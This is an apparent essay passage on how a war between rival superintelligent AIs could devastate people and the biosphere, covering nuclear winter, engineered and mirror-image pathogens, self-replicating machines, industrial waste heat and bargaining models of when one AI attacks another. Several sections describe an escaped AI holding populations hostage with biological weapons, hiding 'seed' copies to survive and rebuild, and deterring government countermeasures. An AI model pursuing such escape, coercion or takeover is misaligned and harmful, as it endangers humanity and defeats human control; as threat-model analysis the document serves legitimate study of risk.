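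*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the camps. It considered wars of 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It assumed that countries would probably use only about half of their weapons, so its largest war has less than half as many warheads as the largest in the table. The committee wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. It describes climate modelling as relatively robust and attributes much of the uncertainty to the fires at the start of the chain and human behaviour at the end. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

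Some newer work suggests that a small nuclear war could do more harm than its size implies. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling by Zhihong Zhuo's team in which a small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer at least as much as a larger one further north. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The deaths would continue for about a century, because exposure raises a person's risk for life. That toll is tiny compared with a famine's. Both results also assume a certain amount of soot, so the dispute about fires applies to them too.

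Estimates of the death toll still range widely. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. Toon was one of Xia's co-authors, so the lecture isn't independent support for the famine estimates. The figure of 5.3 billion deaths is best read as a forecast of what might happen if thousands of warheads hit cities, the cities burned fiercely and countries stopped trading food.

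Even if the fires were small, many people would still die far from the explosions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail in countries that were not bombed.

### Other species in a nuclear winter

Wild plants and animals would have little time to adapt to sudden cold. The light available to ocean plants would fall by up to half in the worst cases the National Academies committee reviewed. Xia's team estimated that the largest war would cut ocean plant growth, which feeds nearly all marine life, by 37%. Changes in ocean chemistry would threaten coral reefs for years afterwards. On land, forests at high latitudes would grow more slowly, some species would die out locally, and hungry people might clear tropical forest to plant crops. Other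 species would spread into abandoned fields.

The nearest precedent for a nuclear winter is the asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species. Toon describes its effects as physically similar but more extreme. Since about a quarter of known species survived it, a large nuclear winter would probably not destroy the biosphere, though it could cause many extinctions. The soot would also eventually clear. Biologists have far better models of gradual warming than of abrupt cooling, so this judgement could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

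### Disease as a weapon against a machine's helpers

No disease can infect a computer. An AI could use one only against the people who keep its rival running, or as a threat.

A contagious disease would be a clumsy way to kill particular people, because it would spread to others. If the leader wanted to kill the newcomer's ten thousand engineers, it could send drones. A disease would also endanger any engineers the leader still needed. The weapon would make most sense for an AI that could manage without people and was fighting one that couldn't. Such an AI might not care who else caught the disease, and the number of collateral deaths could be enormous.

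*Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to human health this century. The commission counted biological weapons under malicious use of AI. Its ranking is mainly evidence about what people might do with AI, and only weak evidence about what rival AIs would do to each other.

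A disease that infected only humans would spare most other species, so only something that could infect a very wide range of living things would endanger the biosphere.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, for example, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each.

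In December 2024, the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror-image bacterium might escape much of that recognition in people, animals and plants. The viruses and tiny predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, with no way to remove the bacterium once it had spread.

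This warning is based on what biologists know about immunity, since nobody can safely run the experiment. Adamala's group thought in 2024 that such an organism was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances. A superintelligence could presumably shorten that time.

An AI would seem to gain little from releasing mirror-image bacteria, which wouldn't damage a rival's machines and would work slowly and unpredictably against the rival's human helpers. An AI might still prepare them as a threat, and an accident or a miscalculation could then lead to their release. They are an unlikely weapon, but one of the few that could plausibly destroy much of the biosphere without the attacker having to keep fighting.

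### Holding populations hostage

Carl Shulman told Patel in a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that biological weapons require less physical equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, so an escaped AI that owned little could acquire one early. If the AI could kill most people on Earth, it would have the kind of deterrent that only nuclear superpowers have now. A government that wanted to bomb the AI's data centres would have to consider whether its own citizens would survive the retaliation.

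Patel objected that governments might accept terrible losses rather than lose all power to the AI. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which they might catch up, or the AI might keep a promise to treat people well. He didn't think the threat alone would be enough to take over the world, but it could deter many countermeasures while the AI built robots and factories.

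The same threat would work less well against another AI. A rival that didn't need people or care about them would give up nothing to save them. One that valued all available resources at 100 and human survival at 1 would give up at most 1% of the resources. A rival that needed human engineers to win the war would give up much more. So the threat would work best early on, while AIs still depend on people.

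The threat of mutual destruction, which helps keep two nuclear states from going to war, may also deter AIs less. Shulman suggested that an AI may not mind losing individual copies, since developers create and delete copies constantly during training. Its goals could survive if a few copies did, along with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Shulman calls these copies and equipment a seed. An AI with a hidden seed could use the most destructive weapons available and then rebuild.

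In Fearon's bargaining model, if two equal AIs would each lose 30% of the prize in a war, both would prefer any split between 20/80 and 80/20 to fighting. If seeds cut those losses to 1%, they would both prefer a split to fighting only if it fell between 49/51 and 51/49. Both figures cover only the AIs' own losses, and the war would kill people in either case, so AIs that are better at surviving a catastrophe have less reason to avoid causing one.

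Shulman acknowledged that a seed would be very hard to build. With present technology it would have to be enormous, because making chips requires global supply chains. Fitting one into a few remote sites would take much more advanced and flexible manufacturing. An AI would also have to be confident that its rival couldn't find those sites.

The number of AIs also affects how likely they are to fight. Shulman compared them to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one neighbour risks its life to remove one competitor out of many, and the lions that stay out of the fight benefit. If there were a dozen AIs and two ruined each other, the other ten would be left in control of the world. If there were only two, only humans could gain from staying out, and they may be unable to take advantage of it.

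### Machines that eat the living world

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in about 1,000 seconds. If nothing slowed the doubling, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Writers soon called this scenario grey goo.

Self-replicating machines could kill people even if they weren't designed to attack people or a rival AI. Living things contain carbon and stored energy that small machines could use, so an AI that needed an army quickly might use a forest as raw material. If the machines also consumed crops, people would die as a side effect.

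The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas examined the physical limits on ecophagy, or eating the environment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). He estimated that turning living matter into machines would take about 100 million joules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas chose 4°C as roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice immediately.

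If the energy used per kilogram is fixed, the heat that self-replicating machines release each second is inversely proportional to the time they take to consume a given amount of living matter. Finishing in two months rather than 20 would release heat ten times as fast. Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect any such attack early and respond. Drexler's figure of two days doesn't account for the heat limit, the time machines need to travel or the difficulty of finding every element they require.

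These results are less reassuring in a war between superintelligences. Heat might alert people to an attack that they had no means of stopping. A rival AI would be better able to stop it, and would have good reason to because the machines would strengthen its enemy. But its defence might consist of its own self-copying machines, which would also need raw material. Twenty months is also a short time for humanity, since machines working at a steady pace would consume about 5% of the living world each month, and harvests would fail long before they finished. A design that used a tenth of the energy could also work ten times faster while producing the same warming.

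Nobody has built anything close to such a machine, and chemists have disagreed about whether anyone could. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already assemble complex molecules without such fingers. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-replicating machines were possible.

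Drexler's view also changed. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that live off the environment. Fixed factories with supplied materials would be simpler and more efficient, so runaway replication would happen only if someone deliberately designed machines to do it. This is a good argument against an accident in a factory, but a weaker one against runaway replication in a war, where an AI might want machines that could survive without a supply line.

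Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves quickly using materials around them. But bacteria have competed with the rest of life for billions of years without consuming it, so an artificial machine would need some large advantage over them to do so. Larger robots and factories that build more of themselves require technology that is much less speculative, and they could do similar damage more slowly by covering land and heating the planet.

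### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
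|---|---|---|
| All of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Probably not | People are too numerous and spread out, and the smoke and fallout would not reach the levels needed |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster climate change from ordinary emissions | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Plausibly | An AI would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes without being stopped |

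Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and be able to keep going after society collapsed. The team also concluded that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, according to Scientific American.

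A superintelligence would remove much of the protection these requirements offer. It would be far better than any human at breaking into weapons systems and factories, and at persuading people. It might not need to hide anything once a war was in the open, but it could carry on without people only if it had become self-sufficient by then.

The requirement to aim for extinction is different, because greater intelligence doesn't give an AI that aim. An AI trying to defeat a rival AI has no reason to search for a fishing village on a remote island, or to make greenhouse gases that would heat its own computers as well as the enemy's. Vermeer's word "accident" doesn't quite describe collateral deaths, since a superintelligence would foresee them and attack anyway. But the last survivors would still be the hardest people to kill, and no AI in such a war would be trying to kill them.

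This protection is weakest against weapons that keep spreading without further orders. A mirror-image bacterium or a machine that ate living matter could reach the island even if no AI targeted it. Both are speculative, whereas nuclear weapons and dangerous diseases already exist.

A war could also combine several disasters. If famine after the largest nuclear war left 20% of eight billion people alive, and a disease then killed 99% of them, sixteen million would remain. If the loss of industry killed seven-eighths of those, two million would still be alive, many times more than Vermeer's few thousand. This calculation treats the disasters as independent, which they wouldn't be. Hunger makes people more vulnerable to disease, and refugees might carry infection to the places that still had food. But the same places might also escape several disasters. In Xia's largest war scenario, Australia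 can still feed its people and New Zealand is hit less hard than most countries, and both are islands that could try to close their borders.

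## Stripping resources and heating the planet in an industrial race

Rival AIs could ruin the Earth just by building industry, even if they never attacked each other. Factories and power plants take up land, water and metal, and nearly all the energy they use ends up as waste heat. How soon this would kill people depends on how fast industry can grow once it no longer needs human workers. Very fast growth in which robots and factories build more of themselves is called an industrial explosion.

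### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages.

In the first stage, AIs direct human workers. An AI might talk a novice through wiring a factory as well as the best electrician could. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones. They also expect about twice as many people to do manual work once AIs have taken over desk jobs, and companies to be better run. Altogether, they guess physical output might rise tenfold.

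This is the least certain of their estimates. Readers doubted that office workers would move into factories quickly, or that an AI could guide people's manual work closely enough for everyone to work like an expert. Better instructions also don't supply bricks or machine tools. But this would be the safest stage for people, because the AIs would still need them.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, it could double in about a year. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on price declines in other industries, they expect the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the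 stock, the first ten doublings would take about five and a half years, instead of ten at a constant one-year pace. They had no trustworthy price records for robots, so the acceleration is much less certain than the one-year starting point.

The third stage relies on much smaller machines, which can be faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar take their evidence from biology, where complex organisms with brains can reproduce quickly. In ideal conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks. But fruit flies can't make computer chips, and they feed on sugars that other organisms have already made.

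Some readers thought these figures were too slow, since evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory. Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which is now most of a year. Better panels or fusion power could remove that limit, but nobody has built either the panels or the tiny factories. Doubling in a week is not known to be impossible, but it is still speculation.

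### Testing the one-year estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tested the second stage by a different method in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Governments publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, such as the coal that steelmakers buy and the steel that machinery makers buy. Binder used American tables covering 398 industries to work out how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything it made went into further growth.

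| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with round-the-clock shifts and normal maintenance | Doubling time if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus a share of output for people | 26 months | 15 months |

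These results support Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about a year, and they don't depend on guesses about new inventions. In the third part of the series, Binder shortens the doubling time to four to eight months using only existing or past methods. A robot economy wouldn't need offices. It could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner and bring back factory designs from 1947 that used more workers and less equipment. One reader argued that machines a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks. However, delays such as waiting for concrete to set matter more as growth speeds up.

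The main correction is that growth would start more slowly, because today's economy produces too little machinery and metal to switch to maximum growth at once. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If each later doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 14 years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) also considers how long factories take to build and where the parts would come from, since robots can't be copied like software.

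In a preliminary paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti object more broadly that if some tasks still need people, those "weak links" limit total output even when machines do everything else. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then AIs would probably have automated the remaining tasks. If they hadn't, growth would stall after a little over four doublings, which could still take a great deal from people but would be far too little to overheat the planet.

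### What people would lose first

Electricity would probably run short early. If the supply takes four years to double, an AI that tries to double its use within a year has to take power from other users. A city that shared a power station with that AI could lose power to its water pumps even if nobody attacked the station.

Machinery would run short too. In Binder's fastest-growth scenario, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% now. Binder expects investors to bid so high for machines and construction workers that ordinary goods become more expensive at first. Steel and motors that a town needed to replace its worn-out pumps would go into robots instead. After a takeover, people might have no money to compete for supplies, and there might be no government to ration what was left.

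Oil is the one natural resource that Binder expects to run out quickly. Building enough equipment to double the economy twice would use up most of what remains, and most of the world's tractors and lorries burn diesel. Metals would last longer. Miners would have to work poorer deposits, and extracting copper or nickel might take two to three times as much equipment, but mining is only about 1% of the economy. A shortage of metal therefore wouldn't stop the AIs before they had done serious damage. For an AI in a hurry, the quickest source of refined copper might be the cables people are using.

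How much farmland people would lose depends on the AIs' source of power. If the AIs raised the world's energy use tenfold with solar farms that yielded an average of 20 watts per square metre of land, the farms would cover about 9.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the Sahara. At a hundred times today's use, they would cover nearly two-thirds of all the land on Earth. The AIs could start with deserts, but flat farmland near existing factories and power lines would often be quicker to use.

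Floating solar panels would spare the land, and across most of the open ocean they would shade relatively little life. Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that most of the open ocean is effectively a desert, because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water. But panels along coasts, or where currents bring nutrients back up, would shade much of the marine food chain.

Cooling could take a lot of water. If energy use rose tenfold and the AIs got rid of half the resulting heat by evaporating fresh water, they would use about 1,250 cubic kilometres a year, almost a third of what people now take from rivers, lakes and wells for all purposes. They could use seawater or air instead, but an AI in a race might choose a nearby river to avoid spending extra time on pipes and fans.

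### The heat balance

Earth absorbs an average of about 235 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface and radiates the same amount back into space. Heat from human energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is too little to matter. If industry adds much more, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too.

A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If *Q* is the heat that industry adds to each square metre, and there is no greenhouse effect, the temperature *T* in kelvins settles where:

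235 + *Q* = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴

With *Q* near zero, the formula gives 254 kelvins, or −19°C. The real average is about 15°C because the atmosphere traps heat, so the formula is more useful for estimating changes in temperature than the temperature itself. A thousandfold rise in energy use makes *Q* about 40 and warms the planet by roughly 10°C. A ten-thousandfold rise warms it by about 70°C.

A thousandfold rise in energy use takes only ten doublings, which is ten years if use doubles every year and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

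Published work suggests the formula underestimates the warming. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024) estimates that using 10,000 terawatts, roughly 500 times what people use now, would warm Earth by about 15°C. The formula gives 5°C. The higher figure allows for feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. The last column of the table applies the same rule of 0.75°C per added watt per square metre to other levels of energy use.

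| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming by the simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 1°C | 3°C |
| 500 times | 9 | 20 | 5°C | 15°C |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 | 10°C | 30°C |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 400 | About 70°C | Too far outside present conditions to estimate this way |

Climate scientists developed that rule for warming of a few degrees, so even the 30°C figure is rough.

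In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use a version of the formula that includes today's greenhouse effect and get about 12°C of warming for a thousandfold rise. They say this is probably an underestimate because it leaves out further changes to the atmosphere. They also collect estimates of how much warming life could tolerate. Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to collapse ecosystems worldwide, because species depend on one another. At 10 to 12°C, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for humans and many other mammals. At around 42°C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space.

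On these figures, warming would pass 6°C after eight or nine doublings and 12°C after nine or ten. Balbi and Lingam, writing about civilisations in general, found that even 1% growth a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At that rate, each doubling takes 70 years. An AI race would have the same physical effect much sooner.

The table gives the temperatures at which the planet would eventually settle, but the oceans would delay the warming because water heats slowly. At a thousand times today's energy use, industry would need about three months to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 1°C, even if no heat escaped. So if industry doubled every week, it could complete ten doublings before most of the warming arrived. Three more weeks of growth would cut those three months to about eleven days. Air over land would warm sooner than the sea, especially near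 the factories.

### Which energy sources add heat

Burning coal, oil and gas or splitting nuclear fuel adds new heat, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Fusion and power beamed down from space would also add heat. Wind and hydroelectric power use energy from sunlight the Earth has already absorbed, and that energy would have turned into heat anyway.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason, but solar panels still add some heat, because they are darker than most ground and absorb light that would otherwise have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they produced. If such panels supplied a thousandfold rise in energy use, they would add 12 watts per square metre instead of 40, and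 warm the planet by about 3°C on the simple formula or 9°C with feedbacks. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb and can add more heat for the same power, particularly over bright desert, though they might add very little over dark ocean.

Solar power is more seriously limited, because panels with 22% efficiency would have to cover roughly the entire surface of the Earth, sea included, to supply a thousand times today's energy use. Panels with twice that efficiency, which Shulman considers possible, would still have to cover half of it. Wind, tides and underground heat can't fill the gap. According to the technosignature paper, they couldn't sustain even about 1,000 terawatts, some 50 times present use. AIs that relied on sunlight would therefore crowd out life by covering the surface. Fusion would take up little land but heat the planet much more.

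Fossil fuels would do their damage earlier, through greenhouse gases. The gases that people have already released trap 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times the waste heat from all human energy use. If AIs expanded today's mix of fuels 32-fold, or five doublings, they would emit about as much carbon dioxide every 18 months as people have emitted from fossil fuels in all of history. Waste heat would still be minor at that point. Binder thinks there is enough coal to power growth for a long time, so the climate could fail well before the heat limit if the AIs didn't care what they burned.

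### Would the oceans boil?

Shulman sees heat as the limit on how much energy anyone can use on Earth. If people built too many nuclear power stations, he said, "eventually the oceans would boil". He is right about the physics, but boiling the oceans would take an enormous amount of energy.

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, most of it only a few degrees above freezing. Each kilogram needs about 0.4 million joules to reach 100°C and another 2.3 million to turn into steam. Boiling the oceans away would therefore take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as humanity would use in six million years at the present rate. An industry using energy 10,000 times faster than humanity does now would need 600 years to do it, even if no heat escaped into space.

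Fuel wouldn't be the obstacle if fusion worked. Seawater contains a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusing the deuterium in one litre could release more than a thousand times the energy needed to boil that litre.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a lower threshold, which it calls the Kelvin Limit, where waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100°C. On the simple formula, reaching it takes about 21,500 times today's energy use, or a little over 14 doublings, though it would take less with a greenhouse effect.

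People would be dead long before then. Ten doublings would make much of the land too hot for them, and crops would fail sooner. An AI could use thousands of times less energy than it takes to boil the oceans and still leave almost nothing alive on land, so "boiling the oceans" is a poor description of the danger. The AI might well stop before that point for its own sake, because its computers must shed heat, which gets harder as the air and water around them warm up.

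### Moving industry into space

An AI could keep growing without heating the Earth if it built elsewhere. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does. Computers are especially easy to move because they produce information, so they don't need to be near their users. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes putting AI data centres in orbit, where radiators could send their heat directly into space. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) suggests that waste heat might push any growing civilisation to spread beyond its home planet.

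Two billion is about 31 doublings, so the few extra doublings an AI could gain by ruining Earth would matter very little in the long run. An AI that was alone, or that trusted its rivals, could limit its industry on Earth to perhaps 50 times today's energy use and build the rest in space. If it cared about people even slightly, it could spare them this way while giving up little.

Moving into space would slow growth at first, because factories on Earth would have to build the first rockets, mining machines and solar panels instead of machines that help industry on Earth to double. Suppose a rocket burns 400 million joules of fuel for each kilogram it lifts, and each kilogram of solar equipment in orbit produces 100 watts. The equipment would take 46 days to produce as much energy as the rocket burned to launch it. In that time, a rival that stays on Earth would grow by only 9% if its industry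 doubles every year, but almost a hundredfold if it doubles every week.

So an AI might start building in space too late, or not at all, for fear that its rival would gain an advantage by growing faster. A rival that kept building on Earth for longer might even be able to launch a much bigger fleet and claim the Moon and the asteroids first. The warming would also affect both AIs, whichever one caused it, so an AI that held back would still suffer much of the heat without gaining the extra factories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* likewise describes restraint as unstable under competition. A treaty limiting growth on Earth could change those incentives if each side could check that the other was complying.

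An AI could also try to cool the planet while it kept building. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. To cancel 40 watts of added heat per square metre, a shade would have to block about 17% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Plants and a rival's solar panels would lose roughly the same share of their light, which might give the rival a reason to destroy the shade.

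A better argument for optimism is that the AIs could set up factories in space before waste heat alone becomes a serious danger, starting with small ones that grow on lunar or asteroid material. Industry can double six or seven times before then. At one doubling a year, the AIs would have six or seven years, which is ample time and also allows for the peace that some forecasters expect before anyone has so much industry. At one doubling a week, they would have about a month and a half, less time than the solar equipment in the example needs to recover the energy used to launch it. Even with years to prepare, an early move into space would not help people who had already lost their electricity, farmland and water while the AIs built the first factories.

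## Would a short or limited war spare people and the biosphere?

A war between AIs could end within days and still kill people for years, depending on what the fighting leaves behind. How long the fighting lasts depends largely on whether one AI can disable the other before it can defend itself.

### How quickly one AI could win

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the opening of such a war by comparing the lag time *L* with two other lengths of time. The attack time *A* is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers its rival. The defence time *D* is how long the newcomer needs to protect itself. The leader wins outright if:

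*A* < *L* + *D*

In the example of the two companies' systems, the lag is 21 days. If the newcomer needs three days to build its defences, it becomes safe on day 24, so the leader has to attack before then.

If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely, because computer security tends to favour attackers when neither side has invested much. Suppose the newcomer's software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds one at random. The newcomer will almost certainly repair a different flaw from the one the leader uses. But if the newcomer repairs 990 of them, a leader that finds ten has only about a 10% chance of having found one that still works. Two superintelligences could both search very thoroughly, so the advantage might pass to the defender over time.

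Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. In one of their cases, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. They don't give units, but days are a natural reading. On average the newcomer is ready 12 days before the attack, and the leader wins only 0.3% of the time.

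The next table keeps their attack and defence times and changes the lag. Recent evidence on the lag comes from Epoch AI, which found that 17 models led its capability index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same score.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the leader wins outright |
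|---|---|---|
| 0 days | The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI | Close to 0 |
| 15 days | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case | 0.3% |
| 21 days | The example of the two companies | 8% |
| 49 days | The median time a model has led | Almost 100% |
| 49 days, with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3 | The same median, with more uncertainty | 77% |

The fourth row looks nearly certain only because it assumes we know the lag to within a few days. The last row is more realistic, since some leads have lasted far longer than seven weeks.

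Seven weeks may also be too short, because a developer can replace its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row, although a rival may have matched o1-mini sooner. The gap is wider between countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap may also be wider in the skills that matter most in a war. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged proprietary ones by about four months in general ability this year, but according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for hacking was six to seven months behind in October 2026.

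With these attack and defence times, the odds pass 50% at a lag of 27 days. The attack time matters just as much. If the leader could attack in six days, as in another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cases, a three-week lag would make victory almost certain. We can't tell from the evidence on lag whether a war would be short, because nobody has comparable evidence on how long one superintelligence would need to disarm another.

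### When the first attack fails

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a single exchange and leave longer wars to future work. In their model, an attack either permanently disempowers the rival or fails completely. A real attack might destroy 80% of the newcomer's data centres and leave it able to fight on with the rest. It might also miss copies hidden on ordinary computers, and those copies could rebuild or retaliate months later.

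In a later version of the model, an AI weighs the gains from victory against the losses from failure. It attacks if its chance of winning is greater than:

(value of peace − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure)

Suppose that, to an AI, victory is worth 100, peace 50 and a failed attack 45. The AI will attack if it has more than a 9% chance of winning. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 10, the AI will attack only if its chance is above 44%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

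The conditions that make an AI most willing to start a war also make a quick victory less likely. An AI that attacks with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, and a failed attack leaves two enemies with good reason to keep fighting.

More rivals would make a quick victory even harder. In July 2026, six developers had models that scored above 50 on an index where the leader scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If all six produced superintelligences and the leader had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of the other five, it would have only a 33% chance of defeating them all. Millidge (2026) also expects weaker AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate. But these obstacles would also discourage AIs from attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

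Soares expects short fights because he thinks one AI would soon be far stronger than the rest. If he is wrong, a war could last for years.

### What continues after a ceasefire

If every AI stopped fighting after exactly one week, some of the damage would stop too, and some would barely have begun.

| Damage | What continues | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to computer systems | Hidden access and self-copying software stay in place | An order from the AI that wrote the software, or weeks of cleaning and restoring from backups |
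| A destroyed power grid | Deaths from lack of clean water, medicine and food | New transformers, which normally take 12 to 24 months to arrive |
| Soot in the stratosphere | Cold and poor harvests for several years | Time, or some method of removing soot that nobody has yet developed |
| A contagious disease | New infections | Isolation, vaccines or a shortage of people left to infect |
| Self-replicating machines | Copying, unless the machines obey an order to stop | A working stop order, or other machines that destroy them |
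| Heat from industry | Warming for as long as the factories run | Switching them off, although their carbon dioxide would affect the climate for centuries |

If a war lasted a week, a disease whose cases doubled every three days would have infected only about five times as many people by the ceasefire as at the start, so almost all the deaths would come later. Machines that needed 20 months to consume the living world would have consumed about 1% of it. In both cases, an early ceasefire could save nearly everyone if it came with a way to stop the spread, but otherwise it would save hardly anyone.

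An AI could build a stop order into its machines, though nobody could add one to an ordinary virus. The AI would have a selfish reason to include the order, because the machines might otherwise consume its own supplies. But a rival that discovered the order could use it to switch off the whole army. An AI that feared this might leave the order out, even if including it would be safest for everyone else.

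Industrial heat differs from the other harms. The planet would begin to cool once the factories stopped, but a ceasefire would give the AIs no reason to stop them.

A shorter war isn't necessarily less destructive. An AI that destroys 300 power stations in an hour destroys about as many as one that destroys three a week for two years. In the slow war, engineers who could repair two stations a week would keep most of the grid working, and people would have time to store food or leave the cities. In the fast war, everyone would lose power at once and nobody could send help. A short war is good for people if it is short because the attacker needed to hit only a few hundred data centres, but they may be worse off than in a long war if it is short because the first blow destroyed everything within reach.

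### Evidence from human wars

The Gulf War of 1991 lasted about six weeks. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and firefighters put out the last one more than eight months after the ceasefire. Hobbs and Radke flew instruments through the smoke and found that it absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf region (*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, 1992). The smoke stayed fairly low in the atmosphere and cleared quickly, so its global effects were probably insignificant, although some scientists had feared that it would damage harvests across Asia.

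The Gulf War oil fires produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, eight months of burning would have produced under a million tonnes, about a sixth of the soot in the smallest nuclear war that Xia's team modelled. Almost none of the soot from the oil fires reached the stratosphere. So although the Gulf War is good evidence that damage can outlast the fighting, it is weak evidence about a nuclear winter.

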